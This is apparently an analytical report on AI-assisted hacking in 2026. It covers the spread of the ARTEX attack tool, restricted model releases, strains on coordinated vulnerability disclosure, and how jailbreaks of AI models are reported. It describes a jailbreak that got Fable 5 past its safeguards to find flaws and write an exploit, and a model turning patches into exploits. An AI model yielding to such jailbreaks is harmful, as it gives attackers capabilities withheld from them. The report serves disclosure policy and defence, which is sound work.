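ARTEX's developer released the tool publicly and later tried to withdraw it. Сизов dates the release to July, while Greig says it came out on GitHub in August. The FBI has seen malicious use since at least August, so attackers started using the tool within about two months of its release.

On October 8, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings on the South Korean banks, the developer withdrew the code. He said malicious people had abused it and denied responsibility for their crimes. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). By November 24, people had made more than 6,900 copies of that version alone.

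The FBI's November alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), also mentions archived copies, versions for other languages, and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still offering the tool for public download. In December the FBI was still describing recent attacks that used it.

Researchers have tried to measure ARTEX's spread by scanning the internet for its control panels, though they can find only those reachable from outside. Of the 8,427 they found by November 24, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal.

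Other counts are much lower. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) gives a figure from Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that does similar scans, combines 15 AI hacking tools in its count, and its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) puts ARTEX's share at around 70%.

| Period | What the researchers counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
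| Early November | Computers with an exposed ARTEX console | 1,465 | Lake |
| November 23 | Exposed ARTEX consoles that day | about 2,900 | Calculated from Shadowserver Foundation's figures |
| Week to November 24 | Exposed ARTEX consoles at any time that week | about 4,200 | The Hacker News |
| June 1 to November 24 | Exposed ARTEX consoles at any time | 8,427 | The Hacker News |

These figures are compatible. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, so a count over six months will be much higher than a count on one day. The longest count also includes some consoles twice, because it treats a console that moves to a new internet address as a new console.

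Many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers. Shadowserver also runs decoy systems that record who attacks them. Over two weeks in November, more than 80 addresses running AI hacking tools sent traffic to the decoys, equal to about 2% of the number of tools exposed on a single day. The true share of attackers is probably higher, because criminals who pick their targets carefully wouldn't connect to a decoy.

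ARTEX spread much faster after its withdrawal, which The Hacker News writes was supposed to slow it down. New consoles went from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after October 8. But this doesn't show that the withdrawal caused the increase. Most of the 831 consoles that appeared before the withdrawal probably date from September and early October, so ARTEX was already spreading quickly. CrowdStrike then reported that the tool had helped someone steal customer data from banks, which made it known to people who followed security news.

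Official warnings may have had a similar effect. On November 20, a week after the FBI's alert, people copied the English version on GitHub about once every two minutes. Some were presumably defenders who wanted to study the tool, but others may have learned from the warnings that it was worth trying, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

As with ARTEX, the makers of a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, failed to withdraw it. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version in November after attackers abused it, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that other people's copies remained available. Shadowserver's scans found around 500 exposed CyberStrikeAI consoles that month.

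It is harder to say what would have happened if ARTEX's developer had given it only to approved testers from the start. Attackers could have used Cairn or another free tool, and a competent programmer with an AI coding agent can build a simple harness. Still, ARTEX accounted for most of the exposed tools, which suggests users found it easier or had heard of it. Beginners would have lost the most from a restricted release because they are the least able to build a replacement.

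### What defenders can do with the delay

Restricted release can delay misuse, and its value depends on how many weaknesses defenders fix before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders with access fix a constant share of the remaining ones each month. Then:

**flaws left for attackers = 1,000 × (1 − share fixed each month)^months of delay**

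| | Attackers catch up after 6 months | Attackers catch up after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix 10% of the rest each month | 531 | 282 |
| Defenders fix 30% of the rest each month | 118 | 14 |

With these invented numbers, fixing flaws three times as fast for six months leaves fewer unfixed than doubling the delay does. A government or company that can't extend the restriction may therefore still make it more useful, for example by paying for repairs. Anthropic's fund for open-source software could help, because volunteers maintain many of those programs and may not have time to fix many flaws reported at once.

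A fix protects people only after they install it. If that takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's study, a six-month delay leaves about four and a half months to find the flaw and write the patch. The formula also ignores new flaws, which developers add as they change a program.

Defenders did use some of the time. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Tolomia (2026), *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, though flaws must also be fixed after they are found. Some of the benefit didn't depend on restriction. In March, a month before Glasswing, Mozilla released fixes for flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already released to the public.

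The delay also gave some defenders a much longer head start than others. The first 50 organizations had about seven months before November, when anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The utilities and health care companies that joined in June had five. Users of Claude Security had three, and the individuals and small firms that could apply in October had about one. Everyone else had no head start, except through patches that the others produced.

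Those patches protect a small clinic that runs the same browser as Microsoft's employees. They don't protect software that only one organization uses, such as a bank's website for loan brokers, because no Glasswing partner will look for flaws in it unless the bank is itself a partner. A delay also does little against weaknesses that people have known about for years, such as those exploited in some of the South Korean bank attacks.

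## Does publishing a software flaw help those who fix it or those who exploit it?

Attackers can learn about a flaw at several points between its discovery and the day customers install the patch, so the order and timing of disclosure matter.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure releases information about a flaw in stages:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software. Attackers don't hear about it while there is no fix.
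2. The finder sets a deadline for publication, commonly 90 days. This protects customers from a maker that would rather ignore the report, which was the complaint behind the full-disclosure movement.
3. The maker writes a patch, tests it and releases it. Testing protects customers from an update that breaks their systems.
4. The flaw gets a public record with a CVE number, its identifier in a shared catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Customers can then check whether they use the affected software and how urgently they need the patch.
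5. The finder publishes the technical details. Other developers can avoid the same mistake, and outsiders can check that the patch works.

Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw it reports to them (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. For a flaw reported on March 1, the deadline is May 30. If the maker releases a patch on April 20, the team publishes the details on May 20, when customers have had a month to install the patch. If there is still no patch on May 30, the team publishes anyway, and attackers learn the details while customers have nothing to install.

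### Where AI strains the process

A private report keeps a flaw from attackers only if they don't find it themselves. They are now more likely to find it, because many people use similar models to search the same popular programs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and has followed Anthropic's Project Glasswing since it began. If two honest finders can reach the same flaw within months, an attacker with a comparable model can too.

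A patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the changed lines point to the weakness. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a specialist, but GLM 5.3 did it with some Firefox patches before users had received them.

Users often wait longest for fixes to shared code. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap," in which the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that use the component in their products haven't passed it on. Phone owners, for example, have to wait for the phone's maker to release the update.

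*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of real attacks fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This is some evidence that attackers now use published flaws sooner, but the drop may instead reflect a 45% rise in the number of published flaws from one half-year to the next. A surge in new flaws makes the typical exploited flaw younger even if attackers work at the same pace. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, nearly the same as in earlier years.

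Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found a larger change among serious flaws, with confirmed attacks on 146 newly published ones in 2025, up from 71 the year before. On either count, many attacks begin before organizations have fixed the flaw, since the median time to a full fix in Verizon's study was 43 days.

Some flaws are exploited before they are published, so publication can't have enabled the first attacks on them. Of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026, 23% were attacked on or before the day their public record appeared. The share is higher for ransomware. WindPress' *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk* (2026) reports that 56% of the 2025 flaws used by ransomware gangs were first discovered because someone was already exploiting them. Publishing such a flaw warns potential victims,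 but it may also alert attackers who hadn't known about it.

The third source of strain is the number of reports. In June 2026, open-source projects and corporate security teams were telling VulnCheck that they had more reports than they could handle. An AI agent can write a convincing report in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to discover that it is wrong.

One of the best-documented examples is curl, a free data-transfer program included in many other products. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he made public, 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities, six described minor ones, and nine still needed checking.

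### A steady share of a larger total

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the public record of flaws had gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November. That is more than double the total for 2025, according to Jørgenrud (2026) in *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert*. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites a slightly lower count from the tracking site CVE.ICU, 97,664 on November 14.

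Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's catalog of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026, about 1.4% of all the flaws recorded that year. The share was also 1.4% in the first half of the year, but because the total is growing, a steady share means more exploited flaws, as the table shows. The last row is the mid-November totals minus those for the first half of 2026.

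| Period | Flaws recorded | Flaws with evidence of attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | about 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% |
| July to mid-November 2026 | about 62,000 | about 870 | 1.4% |

Newly exploited flaws went from about 80 a month in the first half of 2026 to more than 190 a month afterwards. Most of the increase may have come in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogs, listed 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months, or about 84 a month, and incident response companies reported a surge in break-ins in the autumn. The size of the jump is uncertain because the counts may be based on slightly different definitions and VulnCheck may have added some older attacks late.

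The share of recorded flaws that are exploited can mislead. Zero Day Clock doesn't calculate it, because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which adds records without adding weaknesses. This would lower the share even if software and attackers stayed the same, and the share has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023. Attacks also lag behind publication by months or years, so many of the flaws recorded in 2026 haven't had time to show up as exploited.

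Flaws found by AI have so far been attacked about as often as other flaws. In his half-year report, Garrity matched 1,061 of them with VulnCheck's catalog and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports Garrity's conclusion that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The figures fit that view but can't establish it, because they cover only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason not to report it.

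### Found, reported and fixed

Anthropic's public records show where the process gets stuck. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for the flaws that its models find in open-source software, and these were the figures on November 2:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
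| Reported to maintainers after such a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported far fewer fixes. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the detailed list behind these totals. Poireault adds that the ledger showed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck called the result "a staggering failure."

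Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's dashboard. The 217 are only the patched flaws that the ledger labels "fixed," while Anthropic's 629 include every reported flaw for which it knows of a patch. The trend also depends on which count is used. Between early September and November, VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes, while Anthropic's total rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity had noted in September.

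Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 is therefore weak evidence that other people were finding the flaws first, though VulnCheck also treats it as a sign of this. The 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched are better evidence that different finders are discovering the same flaws.

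Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known patch. In May, it knew of patches for 97 of the 1,596 flaws it had reported, or 6%, according to a post at Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security. By November the share was 12%. It should keep rising because many of the reports were still recent, but finding flaws has become easier than getting them fixed.

The unchecked reports are part of the reason. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate isn't comparable to curl's much lower one, because a firm may confirm a bug that a maintainer already knows about or doesn't intend to fix. The 94% also doesn't cover the 3,225 reports that went out without review. If those were as unreliable as curl's, maintainers would have had to read about 1,800 reports of things that weren't vulnerabilities, though this estimate is weak because it rests on one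 project.

A volunteer with little time can't use Claude's severity ratings to decide which report to open first, because Claude rates most flaws high or critical. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in those categories and the maintainers put 51.3%.

Large companies have coped better. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's July update fixed 622 flaws, three times June's record, and by October the monthly figure was above 1,400. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's ledger omits flaws that partners like Microsoft find and fix in their own products, so it understates what Glasswing has achieved. He also runs a small AI scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. This suggests that maintainers will act on reports they can trust, though a larger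 project might not be able to check every finding.

### A weakness found before anyone was exposed

Publishing the flaw in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, was clearly beneficial. Digital signatures prove that a message or software update really comes from its stated sender. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team, including researchers at a Dutch university and a national research institute, designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

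On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Reducing a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the maximum number of guesses needed to break it from 2^128 to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to develop and check the attack, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). The people involved mostly managed the project and verified calculations. The designers of HAWK withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com later reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

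Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the announcement exposed no users and there was nothing to patch. NIST reviews candidates to find such weaknesses before deployment. Researchers had broken an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop.

Most software flaws are found after the software is in use, when they are harder to fix. If banks and phone makers had already built HAWK into their products, withdrawing it would not have made those products safe. Engineers would have had to replace the scheme in every device, and attackers could have studied the published method in the meantime. Reporting the flaw privately first, with the usual deadline before publication, would then have made sense, though 90 days might have been far too short.

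Anthropic published a second result the same day that shows one way around this. It was a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with some of the steps removed. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) stresses how much the two results differ in quality. The AES attack doesn't endanger anyone's data, but it helps experts judge how much safety margin the full cipher has. Ordinary programs rarely have a weakened version that researchers can practice on in this way.

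The record for software in use is still better than the HAWK comparison might suggest. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on two. At the general rate of 1.4%, the expected number would be about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly one time in twenty. Private reporting may have helped, or attackers may not have reached these flaws yet.

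HAWK's example applies best to unreleased software. A company that runs a strong model on its new program before selling it can fix the flaws it finds without a deadline, a public record or a rush to install patches.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Several organizations have changed their rules to deal with slow patches and the flood of reports.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the maker, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, while still withholding the technical details, according to Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. Companies that use the product can then prepare for a patch, which should shorten the gap that Willis describes. Schneier had mixed feelings about the change. Attackers also learn from an announcement where to look, which helps them more when they can use an AI agent to search. The policy was still a trial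 in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) listed new reports to Apple with deadlines in January.

AI laboratories have become major finders of flaws and have written their own disclosure policies. Anthropic's policy gives maintainers a set time before it publishes the details. By late July, Garrity had counted more than 150 findings that had passed their deadline without Anthropic publishing an update. OpenAI's policy of June 2025 had no fixed deadline by default, because the company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix.

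Secrecy before the deadline makes a laboratory's claims hard to check. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this in the ledger by publishing a hash for each finding, which is a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and check that the text hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the finding was a real vulnerability.

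Glasswing's partners originally had to keep their findings inside the program, but Tolomia reports that Anthropic now lets them tell regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure standards. Large US banks had already passed findings to smaller banks without access to the model.

Open-source projects have mostly tried to reduce the number of reports they must handle in private. curl stopped paying for reports in early 2026 to remove the incentive to send in poor ones. Since October 26, it has asked people to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly and has accepted only serious ones in private. According to Cornelißen, more than 90% of the reports it received in recent years fell below that threshold. Stenberg hopes more people will help assess and fix these flaws in the open.

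For minor flaws, this rule is close to full disclosure. That is a sensible tradeoff if the flaws really are minor, but an attacker can sometimes combine several of them into a serious one. The rule also depends on the finder's judgment of severity. People who rely on Claude's ratings would label most reports as serious and send them privately, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

Google also changed its rewards in May 2026, raising the top reward for Android flaws to $1.5 million and cutting rewards for Chrome (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). When a company pays less for flaws that AI can easily find, it saves money and discourages mass submissions, but it also gives honest finders less reason to report flaws privately.

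Governments have concentrated on flaws that attackers are already using. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report such flaws. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and to the EU agency ENISA, which can warn other countries before the public learns of the flaw.

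When the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned that it would create a store of unfixed flaws that spies could steal or governments could misuse. The duty covers only exploited flaws, so the store should be small compared with the 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026, but the flaws in it would be ones already known to work in an attack.

A CISA directive of June 2026 sets deadlines for US federal agencies to install fixes. Each deadline depends on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, but Cornelißen recommends the same four questions to any team that can't keep up with every patch.

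### Shorter or longer deadlines

People who want shorter deadlines argue that a secret is worth less when others are likely to find the same flaw. If attackers have a constant chance of finding it each month, then:

**chance that attackers find it before the deadline = 1 − (1 − monthly chance)^months**

The monthly chances here are invented.

| Deadline | If attackers have a 5% chance each month | If AI raises it to 20% |
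|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% | 20% |
| 90 days | 14% | 49% |
| 180 days | 26% | 74% |

At 5%, a maker can take 90 days to fix a flaw with fairly little risk. At 20%, attackers have almost even odds of finding the flaw before it is fixed, and customers who don't know about it can't protect themselves by switching off a feature or disconnecting a machine. A short deadline also pushes makers to work faster when they can. AI can help them write and test patches, so 90 days may now be more generous than it was when Project Zero chose it.

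The case for longer deadlines is that publishing an unpatched flaw raises the chance that attackers know about it to 100%. Anthropic had reported almost 1,600 flaws by late May, and more than five months later it knew of only 629 patches in total. Some of the early reports turned out to be duplicates or mistakes, but a strict 90-day rule would probably still have exposed hundreds of unpatched flaws, many of them in programs that volunteers maintain.

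Hurried patches can also fail. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reports that in 2020 Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days before publishing flaws, even when a fix came early, partly so that makers would repair flaws more thoroughly and customers would have time to install the fixes. Project Zero later replaced this policy with the 30-day wait after a fix, which protects customers without giving slow makers extra time.

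One advantage of a single deadline for everyone is that makers can't bargain over it. Google has argued that a simple and consistent policy is worth some inconvenience to a few companies, SecurityWeek reports. But the same 90 days affects makers of browsers and hospital devices very differently. A browser patch reaches most users automatically within days, so a shorter deadline and a short wait before publishing the details would probably help defenders more than attackers. A hospital device has to be updated by hand, so the wait after the patch matters most, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw is while most devices still have it.

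None of these deadlines limits how long a finder can wait before reporting a flaw, since they all start with the report. Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet reported because it lacks the staff. Reporting them all at once would overwhelm the maintainers, but holding them back gives somebody else time to find them. More people to check reports and write patches would help with both problems, which changing the deadlines can't do.

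## Who should be told about a weakness in an AI system?

Coordinated disclosure for software is designed for cases where one maker can fix the product and customers can install the fix. Weaknesses in AI models often don't fit this pattern, so it is harder to decide who should be told about them.

### How a model's weakness differs from a software bug

A programmer can usually fix a browser bug by finding and rewriting the lines of code that cause it, but a jailbreak has no such lines because a model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training. The developer can train the model to refuse more requests, or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. These remedies make the jailbreak fail more often, but they can also block honest users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any model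 fully resistant to jailbreaks.

A jailbreak may also work only some of the time, since a model can answer the same request differently on each try. Suppose one works once in 50 tries. An engineer who tests it 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it work and may dismiss the report. An attacker who automates 1,000 tries will almost certainly succeed. The result can also depend on the model's version, its settings and the product through which people reach it. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

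A browser bug usually affects one browser, but an attack on one AI system will often work on others (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). A researcher may therefore need to alert a dozen or more organizations. Even a weakness in a single model can affect many products, because other companies build on that model.

The CVE catalog isn't designed for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may affect several companies' models to different degrees, and every version may have it. Some other AI flaws fit the catalog. The CERT Coordination Center, which still handles software flaws, can give them CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

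Companies also have less reason to fix a jailbreak than a software bug, because its victims often aren't customers and so can't switch to a competitor. If the jailbreak works on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, a warning may be more useful to likely victims than to the developer.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) contrasted the established process for reporting software flaws with the improvised way people reported harm from AI, and argued that AI needed its own process. At a workshop that year, participants called for standard reports, disclosure programs at AI companies and better ways to share what researchers found. Zhu and colleagues, from the same circle of researchers, say they had also argued for legal protection for people who test AI in good faith.

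Testers need legal protection because they can seldom show that a safeguard fails without getting the model to produce something harmful, which companies' rules forbid. A tester who reports a jailbreak therefore admits to breaking the rules. A company could promise not to sue or ban people who report promptly and harm nobody. A criminal might claim to be a tester, but would have trouble explaining why they never sent the company a report.

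Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts to see what a standard report would need. Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organizations. The number of questions ranges from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from MITRE, a US nonprofit. Longer forms help the recipient sort reports, but people are less likely to finish them.

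The researchers then built FLARE-AI, an online form with six required questions and others that appear only when relevant. It turns the answers into one report that the user can send to developers, security bodies and public databases of AI incidents. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in a dozen separate forms could take a day or more. The version they released in July 2026 was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. Carnegie Mellon, where the CERT Coordination Center is based, says the center's staff will review the reports it receives and contact other affected companies if necessary.

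Telling more people about a weakness can get it repaired in more places, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak before the repairs are ready, telling twelve companies instead of one raises the risk of a leak from 1% to 11%. The added risk may be worth accepting if the other eleven companies' models have the same weakness, since an attacker could find it in any of them. The choice also depends on what each recipient can do.

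| Who hears about it | What they can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Change the safeguards | It may ignore the report or play it down |
| Other developers | Look for the same weakness in their own models | One may leak it |
| Companies that build on the model | Limit what their products can do | They may not know how to test for it |
| Governments | Run their own tests and warn likely victims | They may overreact, or keep the weakness for their own use |
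| The public | Judge how well companies respond | Attackers learn about it too |

### What companies accept

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. They know the problem well, but they would also benefit if developers treated testers better.

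Both companies pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025 each offered as much as $25,000 for one that worked across a whole set of questions about these weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has fixed. It also isn't clear that someone who finds a jailbreak in one company's model may tell another company whose model has the same weakness.

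Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either have no program for reporting vulnerabilities or exclude jailbreaks from it. SpaceXAI gives an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google argues that a disclosure program isn't the right tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work by people from several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also suspect that companies fear lawsuits. A company that has documented a risk may find it harder to deny negligence later, which gives it a reason to leave reports unanswered.

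Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep dangerous outputs and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the weakness is repaired or a deadline passes. They also propose an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, alert all affected companies at once and publish how long repairs take. Part of this already exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much its members actually share.

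Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The company opened the channel after a dispute with the US government.

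### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations. The two differ only in their safeguards, so someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 could get the capabilities Anthropic restricted to those organizations without stealing the model's files or lying on an application.

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models:

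- **June 12:** Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.
- **June 26:** The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100, including federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off.
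- **June 30:** The Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says the government "became aware" of the report but doesn't say how. The administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to Bove, but the letter to Anthropic didn't explain the concern in detail.

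Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked a specific kind of help rather than a wide range of hacking abilities. The company said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that if the government applied this standard to every company, it would essentially stop the release of new leading models.

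When Anthropic later tested this claim, every model it tried, including the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little risk. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, which might have worked on tasks the researchers hadn't tried. Anthropic, whose product was at stake, says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos and that CAISI, the government's testing center, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

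Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and to provide computing power for their tests. It presented these as its own commitments, so it isn't clear which the government had demanded. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove reports.

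### What the law allowed

The government didn't publish the order, so nobody outside the government and Anthropic could check its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that export computer chips to China.

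Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The chip letters usually concern particular buyers, but this order covered every foreigner in the world. The connection between a jailbreak that finds minor software flaws and weapons of mass destruction is also unclear, though the government may have been relying on a different law or had more evidence.

Another question is why the order covered only Anthropic, if other companies' models could do the same things. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so some people suspected that the government was singling it out. Just Security points out that Commerce could have answered them by stating publicly what threat it saw and what companies had to do about it.

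The order also affected Anthropic's customers. Under US export law, letting a foreigner inside the country use controlled technology can count as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could break the rules if a foreign employee used the model indirectly, or if an internal tool automatically sent requests to the model.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objects that there is no process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Such a process would also help people who report jailbreaks, since they could predict what the government might do with their findings.

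### What happens to the incentive to report

Someone who finds a jailbreak now has to consider that reporting it could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. A researcher who wants the weakness fixed may decide to say nothing, or to tell only the developer. A competitor may be tempted to go straight to the government. No public evidence shows that Amazon acted to hurt a rival, and it had something to lose because it sells access to Claude. But if companies can get their rivals' products shut down by reporting weaknesses, the system needs a way to deal with exaggerated reports.

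Developers have a reason to avoid hearing about jailbreaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 50 reports a year, has to pass them all to the government, and faces a 2% chance of a shutdown from each. It then has a 64% chance of at least one shutdown a year, and would do better to stop accepting reports. If only the two most serious reports could lead to a shutdown, the chance would be 4%.

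But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also credit the order with pushing Anthropic to open its new channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks, which has much better terms than its program for weapons. They attribute the better terms to outside pressure, since the risks from weapons are no smaller. Pressure may improve reporting if companies can satisfy the government by showing that they handle reports well, but worsen it if they could lose the product over any report.

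A shared measure of severity could help in deciding who should be told about a weakness. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have drafted one that rates hacking jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below.

| Factor | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
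| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
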